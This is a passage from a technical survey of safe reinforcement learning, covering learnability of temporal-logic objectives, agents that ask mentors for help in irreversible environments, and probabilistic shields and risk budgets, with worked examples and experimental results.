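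T is usually unknown too. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on it in terms of p_min and the number of states, but that bound can be enormous. In the grid experiment, where the smallest transition probability was 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. A designer who knows only p_min has a guarantee that is polynomial in T, but may have to use a value of T so large that the guarantee is useless.

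### Counting the failures during learning

A PAC guarantee covers the final policy. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, published at a conference in 2025, instead bound the shortfall over the whole learning period. The robot learns in episodes and uses policy πₖ in episode k. If v* is the best possible probability of satisfying the rule and vₖ is the probability under πₖ, the regret after K episodes is

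R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

Their algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. For example, if the regret were 10√K, the average shortfall would be 10% after 10,000 episodes and 1% after a million. Extra failures would still rise from 1,000 to 10,000 in total. A low average is therefore a reasonable aim in simulation, but not on a real staircase. The algorithm also needs to return the robot to the start after a failure.

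The main algorithm handles tasks of the form "reach the goal while avoiding bad states". In each episode, it considers all the transition probabilities that fit the data so far, picks the most favourable ones, and follows the best policy for them until it reaches the goal or a deadline passes. For other LTL rules, the robot first learns the map, using a known p_min. It can then identify the end components where it can satisfy the rule with probability one, and these become the goal.

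Majumdar and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed for the map-learning step contains the factor 1/p_min^(2|S|), which is exponential in the number of states, although they call the step polynomial. With ten states and p_min = 0.1, this factor alone is 10²⁰. In a grid-world test, the main algorithm converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

### Learning without knowing when to stop

A learner doesn't need p_min or T if the designer accepts having no bound on the number of samples. An algorithm converges in the limit if the values of its successive policies approach the best value with probability one. The finitary theorem doesn't rule out such algorithms. A robot that keeps trying both doors will eventually see one open. But a designer who knows only that an algorithm converges in the limit can't tell how good its policy is after 100,000 samples, or any other number.

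Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL rules. They suggested long-run average reward as a possible route, since it doesn't discount later rewards. For "eventually reach the office", a reward of 1 at every step after arrival works, because the expected average then equals the probability of arriving. For "visit the charger again and again", they proved that no reward machine (an automaton that issues rewards) works in every environment if it observes only labels such as "charger". A policy that visits the charger rarely but forever can earn a lower average than one that visits it often but has a small chance of getting stuck, even though only the first satisfies the rule with probability one.

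*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) solved both problems. It proves that a correct translation to average reward exists if the designer can build the reward machine for the particular states and actions and the reward can depend on a finite memory of earlier events. Rewards without memory are not enough in general. The paper also gives a learning algorithm for average reward that converges even when the agent can get stuck in different regions, as it usually can in the translated problems. Every LTL rule is therefore learnable in the limit.

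*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives a more direct method for "eventually" rules. At each stage, the algorithm refines its estimates of the unknown parameters, builds a partial model by simulation and computes a memoryless policy from cautious estimates of the probabilities. Each stage has its own PAC guarantee, and the policies become optimal in the limit. The finitary theorem implies that each guarantee can hold only relative to that stage's estimates, which the agent cannot confirm from a bounded number of samples.

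Checking a policy chosen in advance involves the same difficulty. "Always try door 1" reaches the office with probability one in the first building and never reaches it in the second, but samples from the two buildings look the same until the door opens. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies this kind of task, in which the learner must produce a certificate for a given policy. The paper's definition has a confidence level δ but no ε, since the policy either reaches the goal with probability one or it doesn't. The number of samples may depend on δ and on the sizes of the environment, the policy and the rule, but not on the smallest transition probability.

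## From 2021: learning when a mistake cannot be undone

The impossibility results for LTL rules hold even if somebody carries the robot back to the hall after every fall. Without that help, a robot in an unknown building has another problem, because its first fall ends its working life and falling may be the only way it can learn to avoid the stairwell.

### An unmarked door

Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step in the part of a building it knows. An unmarked door locks behind anyone who goes through it. In one building the door leads to a busier wing, where the robot can earn 1 per step forever. In another it leads to the stairwell, where the robot earns nothing more. The two buildings look the same until the robot opens the door.

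Let q be the probability that the robot ever goes through the door. Its long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by 0.5(1 − q) in the first building and by 0.5q in the second. A robot certain to avoid the stairwell has q = 0 and gives up half the achievable reward in the first building. A robot with q = 1/2 loses 0.25 in each building, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. More time doesn't reduce this loss, but a robot that could reset itself would only need to try the door once.

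*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which no action is known to be safe. As with the two jammed doors, two environments differ only in which of two actions is bad. Here the bad action ends all future reward. Every algorithm therefore does badly in at least one of the two environments.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways around this problem into three groups. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge (as a shield built from a model does), or let it ask for help. Most theory takes the first approach, either resetting the agent or assuming that it can reach any state from any other. A less obvious version of this approach compares the agent only with the best that any policy could do from its current state. By that measure,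 a robot at the bottom of the stairwell is performing optimally, because no policy could get any reward from there.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Trying to meet even this lenient standard can lead an agent to disaster. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020, formally published in 2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments never restart, and what happens next may depend on the whole history.

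Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted future reward of policy π after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value any policy can reach from h. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) approaches zero with probability one as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time approaches zero.

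The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value does not approach 1, so the agent never settles into near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause or undergo any given event or lose access to it. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed k-step plan would bring the event about with probability at least ε, for some ε > 0. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must recur with positive long-run frequency. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or becomes "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for no longer being able to destroy itself.

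To see why, suppose the robot has run past the stairwell exactly 20 times. Some computable environment behaves just like the real building until the 21st run and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The robot's records fit both environments equally well. If it keeps returning to the hall but never runs past the stairwell again, then in the second environment it passes up a value of 1 every time, so its value never converges to the optimal value. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore make a 21st run, then a 22nd, and so on forever. If each run has a 1% risk of a fall, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 runs and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

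The theorem doesn't establish how soon the event will happen, or whether the agent will lose access to it first. Losing access may also be harmless, for example if somebody bricks up the stairwell. The argument also depends on requiring the agent to perform well in every computable environment, including many that no designer would take seriously. If a designer can rule out the building where the 21st run leads to paradise, they have no reason to want a robot that tests for it.

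An agent that weighs environments by their probability may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action is worthwhile at first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent never tries the second action again. This behaviour seems sensible, even though the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

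### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must be "sane", which means two things:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still available.
- In every state, it has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The advisor can otherwise be quite poor. In an environment without traps, an advisor that acts at random qualifies if ε is small enough.

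The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both an environment and an advisor, and one of them must be true. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and plan to follow its optimal policy for a fixed interval.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list.
3. If so, take the action. If not, delegate.
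4. Update the beliefs, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

An action that passes the check in the second step is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent can also learn from what the advisor doesn't do. If the unmarked door leads to the busier wing, going through it is optimal, so a sane advisor with ε = 0.1 would do so at least one time in ten. If the door does lead there, the chance that the advisor never opens it when the robot delegates 50 times in front of it is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

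Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the start, so a fall counts in full. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the planning horizon 10,000 times as long therefore cuts the regret per step to a tenth and multiplies the number of delegations by ten. The agent is not certain to avoid a fall, because it may drop the true hypothesis in the fourth step, but the regret bound includes that risk.

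The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, roughly as N^(3/2), so doubling N requires a horizon at least 64 times as long to keep the same bound on regret. The numbers of states and actions must be finite too, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ beforehand.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A robot that sees the world through a camera never sees the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply advice from one situation to another. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume "local generalization", which means that if a mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, each situation is a point in n-dimensional space, and using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x, instead of the answer for x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe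 by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

In this model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of all T payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. As T grows, that chance has to approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help has to approach zero.

Local generalization alone doesn't make this possible. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent faces a million random situations but asks only 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance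 of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly survive. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

The mentor's policy must therefore also come from a known class that is simple enough to be learned if mistakes were harmless. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action and follows its prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and requiring a nearby example limits the harm from each one. Ignoring other factors, the total loss in survival probability shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

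The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this result to reward in MDPs where some moves are irreversible. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the mentor would have reached the busier wing and the agent falls down the stairs, the agent's regret is almost T. If the agent and the mentor start together and the total chance that a mistake ever separates them is R, the agent's regret is at most about T × R. With a version of the earlier algorithm, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

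The total loss and the number of questions both grow sublinearly, so the loss per step and the share of steps with a question approach zero, but very slowly in high dimensions. The table shows T^(−1/(2n+2)), the rate at which both shrink, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Value after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
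| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The regret bound is also proportional to L, which can be large near a hazard. If a step to the left is safe in one place but certain to cause a fall a centimetre further on, L is at least 100 per metre. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure exactly how far the current situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

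### Taking the mentor as the yardstick

Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor, because the advisor sometimes demonstrates each optimal action. The agents in the two papers on asking for help never observe their reward and aim only to match the mentor. Other agents learn from reward and can surpass their mentor, but their guarantees are only relative to the mentor's performance.

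Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents. But it is not guaranteed to be safe overall, because it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

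Cohen and Hutter (2020) added a form of that guarantee in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent takes just enough of its most probable world models to cover a share β of its belief, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It defers to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

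The safety proof uses nearly the same argument as the proof that asymptotically optimal agents try everything. Those agents must try everything because anything untested might lead to very high reward. For any event E that has never happened, the safety proof uses a model that matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. No past observation counts against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account and avoids E.

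More exactly, if w is the initial weight of that model, the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, this bound reaches 99% only if β is at least 0.99999999. The designer doesn't have to describe E, but a computer must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory. The agent's models must also be rich enough to include such events.

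The theorem covers good events as well as catastrophes. Suppose the mentor always uses the slow route and delivers a parcel every three steps, while a lift that nobody has tried would allow one every two. A robot that never takes the lift performs exactly as well as its mentor but permanently loses a third of the achievable reward. The agent can still use familiar actions better than the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions and one yields more reward, their agent will choose the better one more than half the time.

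They gave no rate of convergence. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtained one with a simpler agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. It maximises expected reward and hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L = 99 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step, a 2% risk of immediate and permanent disaster is enough to make it hand over control. It also follows a randomly chosen mentor at times, for increasingly long stretches but less and less often.

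For any ε > 0, the expected number of steps, out of the first T, at which this agent is at least ε worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Mentors with a negligible chance of selection don't count. The scheduled periods with a mentor take up at most about T^(2/3) ln T/(4(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, that is at most about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple, computer-checkable event before a mentor does. A larger L makes the agent more cautious, but the main terms of the bound on its shortfall grow with the square of L.

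Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret, but their notion of regret is weaker than the one that Kosoy and the 2025 paper use in their bounds. Like Cohen and Hutter, they compare the agent's reward with what a mentor could get from the agent's current position, so a fall that ruins every later option adds no regret after it happens. Only their separate safety theorem addresses the fall itself, and it protects the agent only from simple events that its mentors would not cause.

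Another way to change how an agent is judged is to let it stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert and then has to act in an environment that may work quite differently from the expert's. It replaces ordinary regret with "stopped regret", which allows for the learner's choice to abstain. This suits an agent that can stop safely, such as a robot that can wait in the hall, but not a drone in flight.

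## From 2025: requirements that allow a small probability of failure

Some tasks carry a risk that no policy can remove, and in others an agent can avoid all risk only by working very slowly. A designer may then accept a small probability of failure, such as the 0.05 limit that lets the delivery robot take the fast route five times. Under such a limit, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent would have done in situations it never reached.

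*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five states. A lift takes a robot to the first or the second floor, each with probability 1/2. On either floor the robot can take a safe action, which always ends well, or a dangerous one, which always ends in failure. The rule is "fail with probability at most 0.5". If the lift stops on the first floor, the dangerous action is acceptable only if the robot would have taken the safe action on the second. Under the rule "never fail", the dangerous action is wrong on either floor, whatever the robot would do on the other.

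### Constrained MDPs and linear programming

One solution is to plan for every branch at once. A constrained MDP is an MDP in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit d. If a failure costs 1 and can happen only once, the expected total cost, without discounting, equals the probability of failure.

When cost and reward have the same discount factor γ, linear programming can find the best policy. The program's unknowns are numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. They must be non-negative and balance at every state s′:

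Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where start(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The expected reward is Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and the expected cost is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), so the objective and the limit are both linear. In each state, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to its x(s, a).

If the cost is discounted, the limit no longer bounds the probability that a delivery robot ever falls. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always takes the fast route has an expected discounted cost of 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.81), or about 0.0505. A limit of 0.05 on this cost therefore lets the robot take the fast route on 99.3% of its trips, although it will then eventually fall with probability one.

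If the cost is not discounted, the robot has to count its trips. A memoryless robot will eventually fall if it takes the fast route with any fixed positive probability, so it must always take the slow route and earns 3.32 instead of 4.44. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) notes that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist when the reward is discounted and the risk is not. It also notes that linear programming scales poorly to large environments.

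### Comparing each action with the safest one

A shield can need much less computation than a linear program because it only has to evaluate one action at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the δ-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues presented at a conference in 2020. The shield compares actions by the probability of failure if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. It allows an action if δ times this probability is no greater than the lowest such probability in the same state. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. The designer can change δ while the agent is running.

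These comparisons don't limit the total risk. In another example by Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three stages, each with a 0.1 chance of failure. It can avoid the risk in the first two stages but not in the third. If the limit is 0.2, the agent may take one of the avoidable risks, for a total of 0.19, but not both, for a total of 0.271. In each of the first two stages, the probability of failing then or later is 0.19 for the risky action and 0.1 for the safe one, if the agent avoids any later risk it can. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action both times, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1.

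A δ-shield can also be too strict. The delivery robot's slow route has no risk, so any δ above 0 blocks the fast route, even if the robot makes only one trip and would stay within the 0.05 limit whichever route it took. An additive version allows any action whose risk is at most a fixed amount above the lowest available. If that amount is 0.01, the robot is allowed to take the fast route on every trip, and if it keeps doing so it will eventually fall.

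### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall track the total probability of failure by giving the agent a risk budget. The agent maximises discounted reward while keeping the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below p. The designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety but doesn't need to know the rewards.

The method first calculates β(s), the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s. For an unsafe state β(s) = 1, and for any other state

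β(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

Ordinary value iteration starts with 0 for every safe state and applies this equation repeatedly. Its estimates rise towards the true values, so stopping early underestimates the risk. For example, suppose every action on a ledge has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fall and otherwise leaves the robot on the ledge. The robot will eventually fall with probability one, but after 100 rounds the estimate is only about 0.095. Sound value iteration and related methods give an upper bound within a chosen ε of the true value. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used interval iteration, which raises a lower bound and lowers an upper bound until the two nearly meet.

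The method then extends each state s with a budget q, the highest probability of failure still allowed from that point. The starting budget is p. At each step the agent chooses a probability v(a) for each ordinary action and a budget α(s′) for each possible next state. Its choice must meet two conditions:

- **The budgets must not exceed the current one on average.** That is, Σₐ v(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q.
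- **Every next state must have a large enough budget.** That is, α(s′) ≥ β(s′), so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1.

For the delivery robot, p = 0.05. On the fast route, the stairwell has a budget of 1 and a probability of 0.01, so if the robot's current budget is q, the office can have a budget of at most (q − 0.01)/0.99. Five successful trips in a row reduce the budget from 5% to about 4.04%, 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and 0.10%. The remaining 0.10% is too small for the robot to take the fast route with certainty, but the robot can still take it once more with a probability of about 10%. This raises its expected discounted reward from 4.44 to 4.45.

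For a learning algorithm, the extended problem is an ordinary MDP with a restricted set of actions. The budget replaces the trip counter, so the agent needs only the current state and budget to choose an action.

### Why the budget works

The safety theorem is that every memoryless policy in the extended MDP reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. The proof is by induction on n, and the claim is that, from a safe state with budget q, the probability of failing within n steps is at most q. This is true for n = 0. If it is true for n, the probability of failing within n + 1 steps is at most the average budget of the next states, which is at most q. The claim is therefore true for every n, so the probability of ever failing is also at most q.

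The theorem also covers the policies the agent follows during training, but it does not rule out failures. If p = 0.01 and the agent trains for 1,000 episodes, it may fail ten times on average.

If β is exact, the best policy in the extended MDP is also the best of all policies that obey the original rule. Each policy that obeys the rule has some probability of failure from each situation it could reach. An agent can follow the same policy in the extended MDP by using those probabilities as its budgets, so the budget conditions don't exclude any of these policies.

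In practice β is only an upper bound, so the extended MDP may exclude some policies that keep the rule. As the bound approaches the true values, the best reward in the extended MDP approaches the best reward under the rule, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below p. This assumption, Slater's condition, is needed because even a slight overestimate would rule out every policy if the lowest possible risk were exactly p. The theorem does not establish how small ε must be for a given loss of reward.

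### Experiments with risk budgets

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined their method with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and tested it on six tasks. The tasks had from 81 to more than 100,000 states, and the allowed probability of failure ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The shield's model left out the coins because they don't affect safety.

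The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every task, during and after training. It earned the maximum reward of 1, or nearly that, in all four tasks that involved reaching a goal on a grid with bombs or lava. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield. In the two tasks with lava it learned much more slowly, because the unshielded agent could go straight across while the shielded agent had to find a safer way round.

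They also tested two methods that learn to keep cost within a limit but do not guarantee this during training. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for cost to the reward, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation) restricts each update of the policy. Both appeared to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in any task. In further tests with a much looser limit of 0.5, CPO found the optimal policy in two tasks, though more slowly than the shielded agent.

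### Why a shield without budgets cannot match this

An ordinary shield doesn't ask the agent for budgets. It judges each proposed action from the history so far, and Heck and colleagues also let it use the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions and those for its current choice. They ask whether such a shield can still provide correctness and minimum interference, which they call strong safety and strong permissiveness:

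- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent has, the shielded policy keeps the rule.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that already keeps the rule.

When the allowed probability of failure is zero, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee the requirement without losing optimality. Heck and colleagues proved that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can do this.

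The proof uses the robot in the lift, with a limit of 0.5. Suppose a shield provides both guarantees. A reckless robot that takes the dangerous action on both floors always fails, so the shield must change its choice on at least one floor, say the first. A second robot that takes the dangerous action on the first floor and the safe action on the second fails half the time. That is within the limit, so the shield must not change its choices. But when the lift stops on the first floor, both robots have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield can't distinguish them and changes the acceptable robot's choice too. The same argument works if the shield changes the reckless robot's choice on the second floor.

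Changing the first step extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the robot fails immediately with probability 0.05, finishes safely with probability 0.85, and reaches each floor with probability 0.05. Taking the dangerous action on one floor brings the total risk to exactly 0.1, and taking it on both brings it to 0.15.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues describe two shields that each provide one of the guarantees in full. The optimistic shield calculates the total risk as if the agent had behaved as safely as possible on every branch it did not visit. Let V_min(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, and let Q_min(s, d) be the probability if the agent makes choice d in s and is as safe as possible afterwards. The shield keeps a running total of

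Pr(history so far) × [Q_min(s, d) − V_min(s)]

over all the choices along the run. It allows a choice if the total stays at or below the limit minus V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent had behaved as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It adds up how much risk the agent has avoided, compared with the most dangerous policy, and allows riskier actions only once that total is large enough.

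In the three-stage example with a limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield lets the agent add up to 0.1 to the minimum risk of 0.1. The shield allows the first avoidable risk, which adds 0.09, but blocks the second, which would bring the total added risk to 0.171. The most dangerous policy fails with probability 0.271, so the pessimistic shield requires the agent to avoid at least 0.071 of risk first. It therefore blocks the first avoidable risk. Taking the safe action there avoids 0.081, so the shield then allows the second risk.

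Both shields keep this agent within the limit. In the lift example, the optimistic shield allows the dangerous action on both the first and second floors because each time it adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the risk, which is exactly the limit. The reckless robot therefore still fails every time. The pessimistic shield blocks the action on both floors, although the robot could safely take it on one.

In general, the optimistic shield allows every rule-abiding policy but may let the total risk exceed the limit. It guarantees only that the choices along any single run could belong to some rule-abiding policy. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit but may block rule-abiding policies. It blocks a choice only if the choices so far could also belong to a policy that breaks the rule.

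### Saturated shields

A better shield for the lift would allow the dangerous action on only one floor. Another option is to allow the action with probability up to r on the first floor and up to 1 − r on the second, for any r between 0 and 1, since the total risk is then at most r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any more policies. They proved that every MDP has a saturated shield for any limit that some policy can meet.

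There are usually many saturated shields, and the choice between them can greatly affect reward. Suppose the dangerous action earns 10 on the first floor and 1 on the second, and the safe action earns nothing. The robot can earn 5 on average under a shield that allows the dangerous action only on the first floor, but only 0.5 under one that allows it only on the second. Both shields are saturated, so neither is more permissive than the other.

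The proof that saturated shields exist doesn't give a general way to compute one, so Heck and colleagues build approximations from records of an agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the recorded histories and the choice made after each. The shield is changed to allow a choice after that history if even the worst policy it would then allow still satisfies the rule. The order matters, because allowing a useless risk early may prevent the shield from allowing a useful one later.

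An online version builds the shield while the agent is running. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but waits until the episode ends to update its list, because updating during an episode is unsafe. In the lift example, the shield would add the dangerous action on whichever floor the robot reached, because its list contained nothing dangerous on the other floor. Each update would produce a safe shield, but the reckless robot would fail every time.

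### Measuring how much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power manager that serves requests until its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery tasks. For each task, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The table shows the greedy agent's probability of failure first, then the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

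| Shield | Power manager, limit 0.05 | Smaller drone task, limit 0.2 | Larger drone task, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Classical ("never fail") | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479; 100% | 0.240; 100% | 0.139; 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.161; 100% | 0.242; 100% | 0.586; 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Built online | 0.047; 84% | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% |
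| Built from records | 0.050; 85% | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% |
| Built from records, memoryless | 0.044; 84% | 0.054; 24% | 0; 16% |

The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in all three cases, and the pessimistic shield allowed about as much as the classical one. The online shield and the shield with memory built from records used most or all of the permitted risk without exceeding it. In the larger drone task, the additive δ-shield allowed more than those two shields and stayed within the limit, though its design does not guarantee this. It had no effect in the smaller drone task with the same agent and limit.

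Memory mattered most in the drone tasks. A memoryless shield must treat every visit to a state the same way, so it cannot allow a risk only when the agent has been careful earlier. Memory made little difference for the power manager, and with the timid agent the memoryless shield allowed slightly more than the one with memory.

The shields took up to a million steps of behaviour to build, but in most cases came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. The experiments measured the share of choices allowed, which may be a poor guide to reward because an agent can lose most of its reward when a single choice is blocked.

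### How both results can be true

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guarantee safety while preserving the best rule-abiding policy. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because their agent, unlike the theorem's, has to commit to a plan before it knows which branch it will be on.

In the lift example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it between the floors before the lift moves. It can give one floor a budget of 1 and the other a budget of 0, or give both 0.5. A robot that wants to take the dangerous action on only one floor gives that floor the budget of 1. The reckless robot would need a budget of 1 on both floors, but these would average 1, which exceeds the 0.5 it started with. The impossibility proof relies on two robots having identical histories when they reach the first floor, but with budgets their histories can differ before the lift arrives.

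The guarantee holds even if the robot's actions don't match the budgets it assigns. If it gives the second floor a budget of 0 and then tries to take the dangerous action there, the shield blocks it.

However, the agent must be able to choose budgets, so the designer can't simply attach this shield to an agent that outputs only actions. To use the shield with a trained agent, somebody would have to calculate the agent's probability of failure in every situation it could reach, which requires access to its whole policy. Heck and colleagues' shields work with any agent, but they may rule out its best plan. Both methods need an accurate model of the risks.

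### Learning the risks without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts risk budgets to an agent that has no model. Its method, ProSh, limits expected discounted cost. It uses a critic, a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action.

The agent proposes a distribution over actions, with a budget for each. If the average budget is too high, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, just often enough to bring the average down to the allowed level. For example, suppose the budget is 0.5, there is no discounting, and a dangerous action has a cost of 1 and a safe one a cost of 0. If the agent proposes the dangerous action with probability 0.8, the shield replaces the proposed distribution with the safe action 37.5% of the time, which reduces the probability of the dangerous action to 0.5.

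This guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the discount factor for cost is γ_c, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to about 2Δ/(1 − γ_c). With Δ = 0.1 and γ_c = 0.99, this excess can reach about 20, so the bound is of little use to a designer who wants to keep the cost below 10. Early in training the error may be much larger, and the designer usually doesn't know its size.

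ProSh also preserves optimality only in deterministic environments, and then only as the critic's error approaches zero. When an action has several possible outcomes, the agent cannot choose how to divide its budget among them, because ProSh gives each next state its estimated minimum cost plus the same extra allowance. In the lift example, both floors get a budget of 0.5, so the robot can take the dangerous action with probability at most 1/2 on each. If that action earns 10 on the first floor and 1 on the second, the robot earns 2.75 on average, compared with 5 if it could use the whole budget on the first floor. As future work, the ProSh paper suggests learning how to divide the budget.

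Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. In two tasks where the robot had to run without going too fast, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit throughout training. In two tasks where the robot had to circle inside a boundary, the average cost was below the limit after a short initial period. In the last two, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average was mostly below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. CPO earned more reward than ProSh in these last two tasks but exceeded the limit even late in training. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a budget, was safe in all six tasks but earned very little reward in the last two.

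### Rules about future risk

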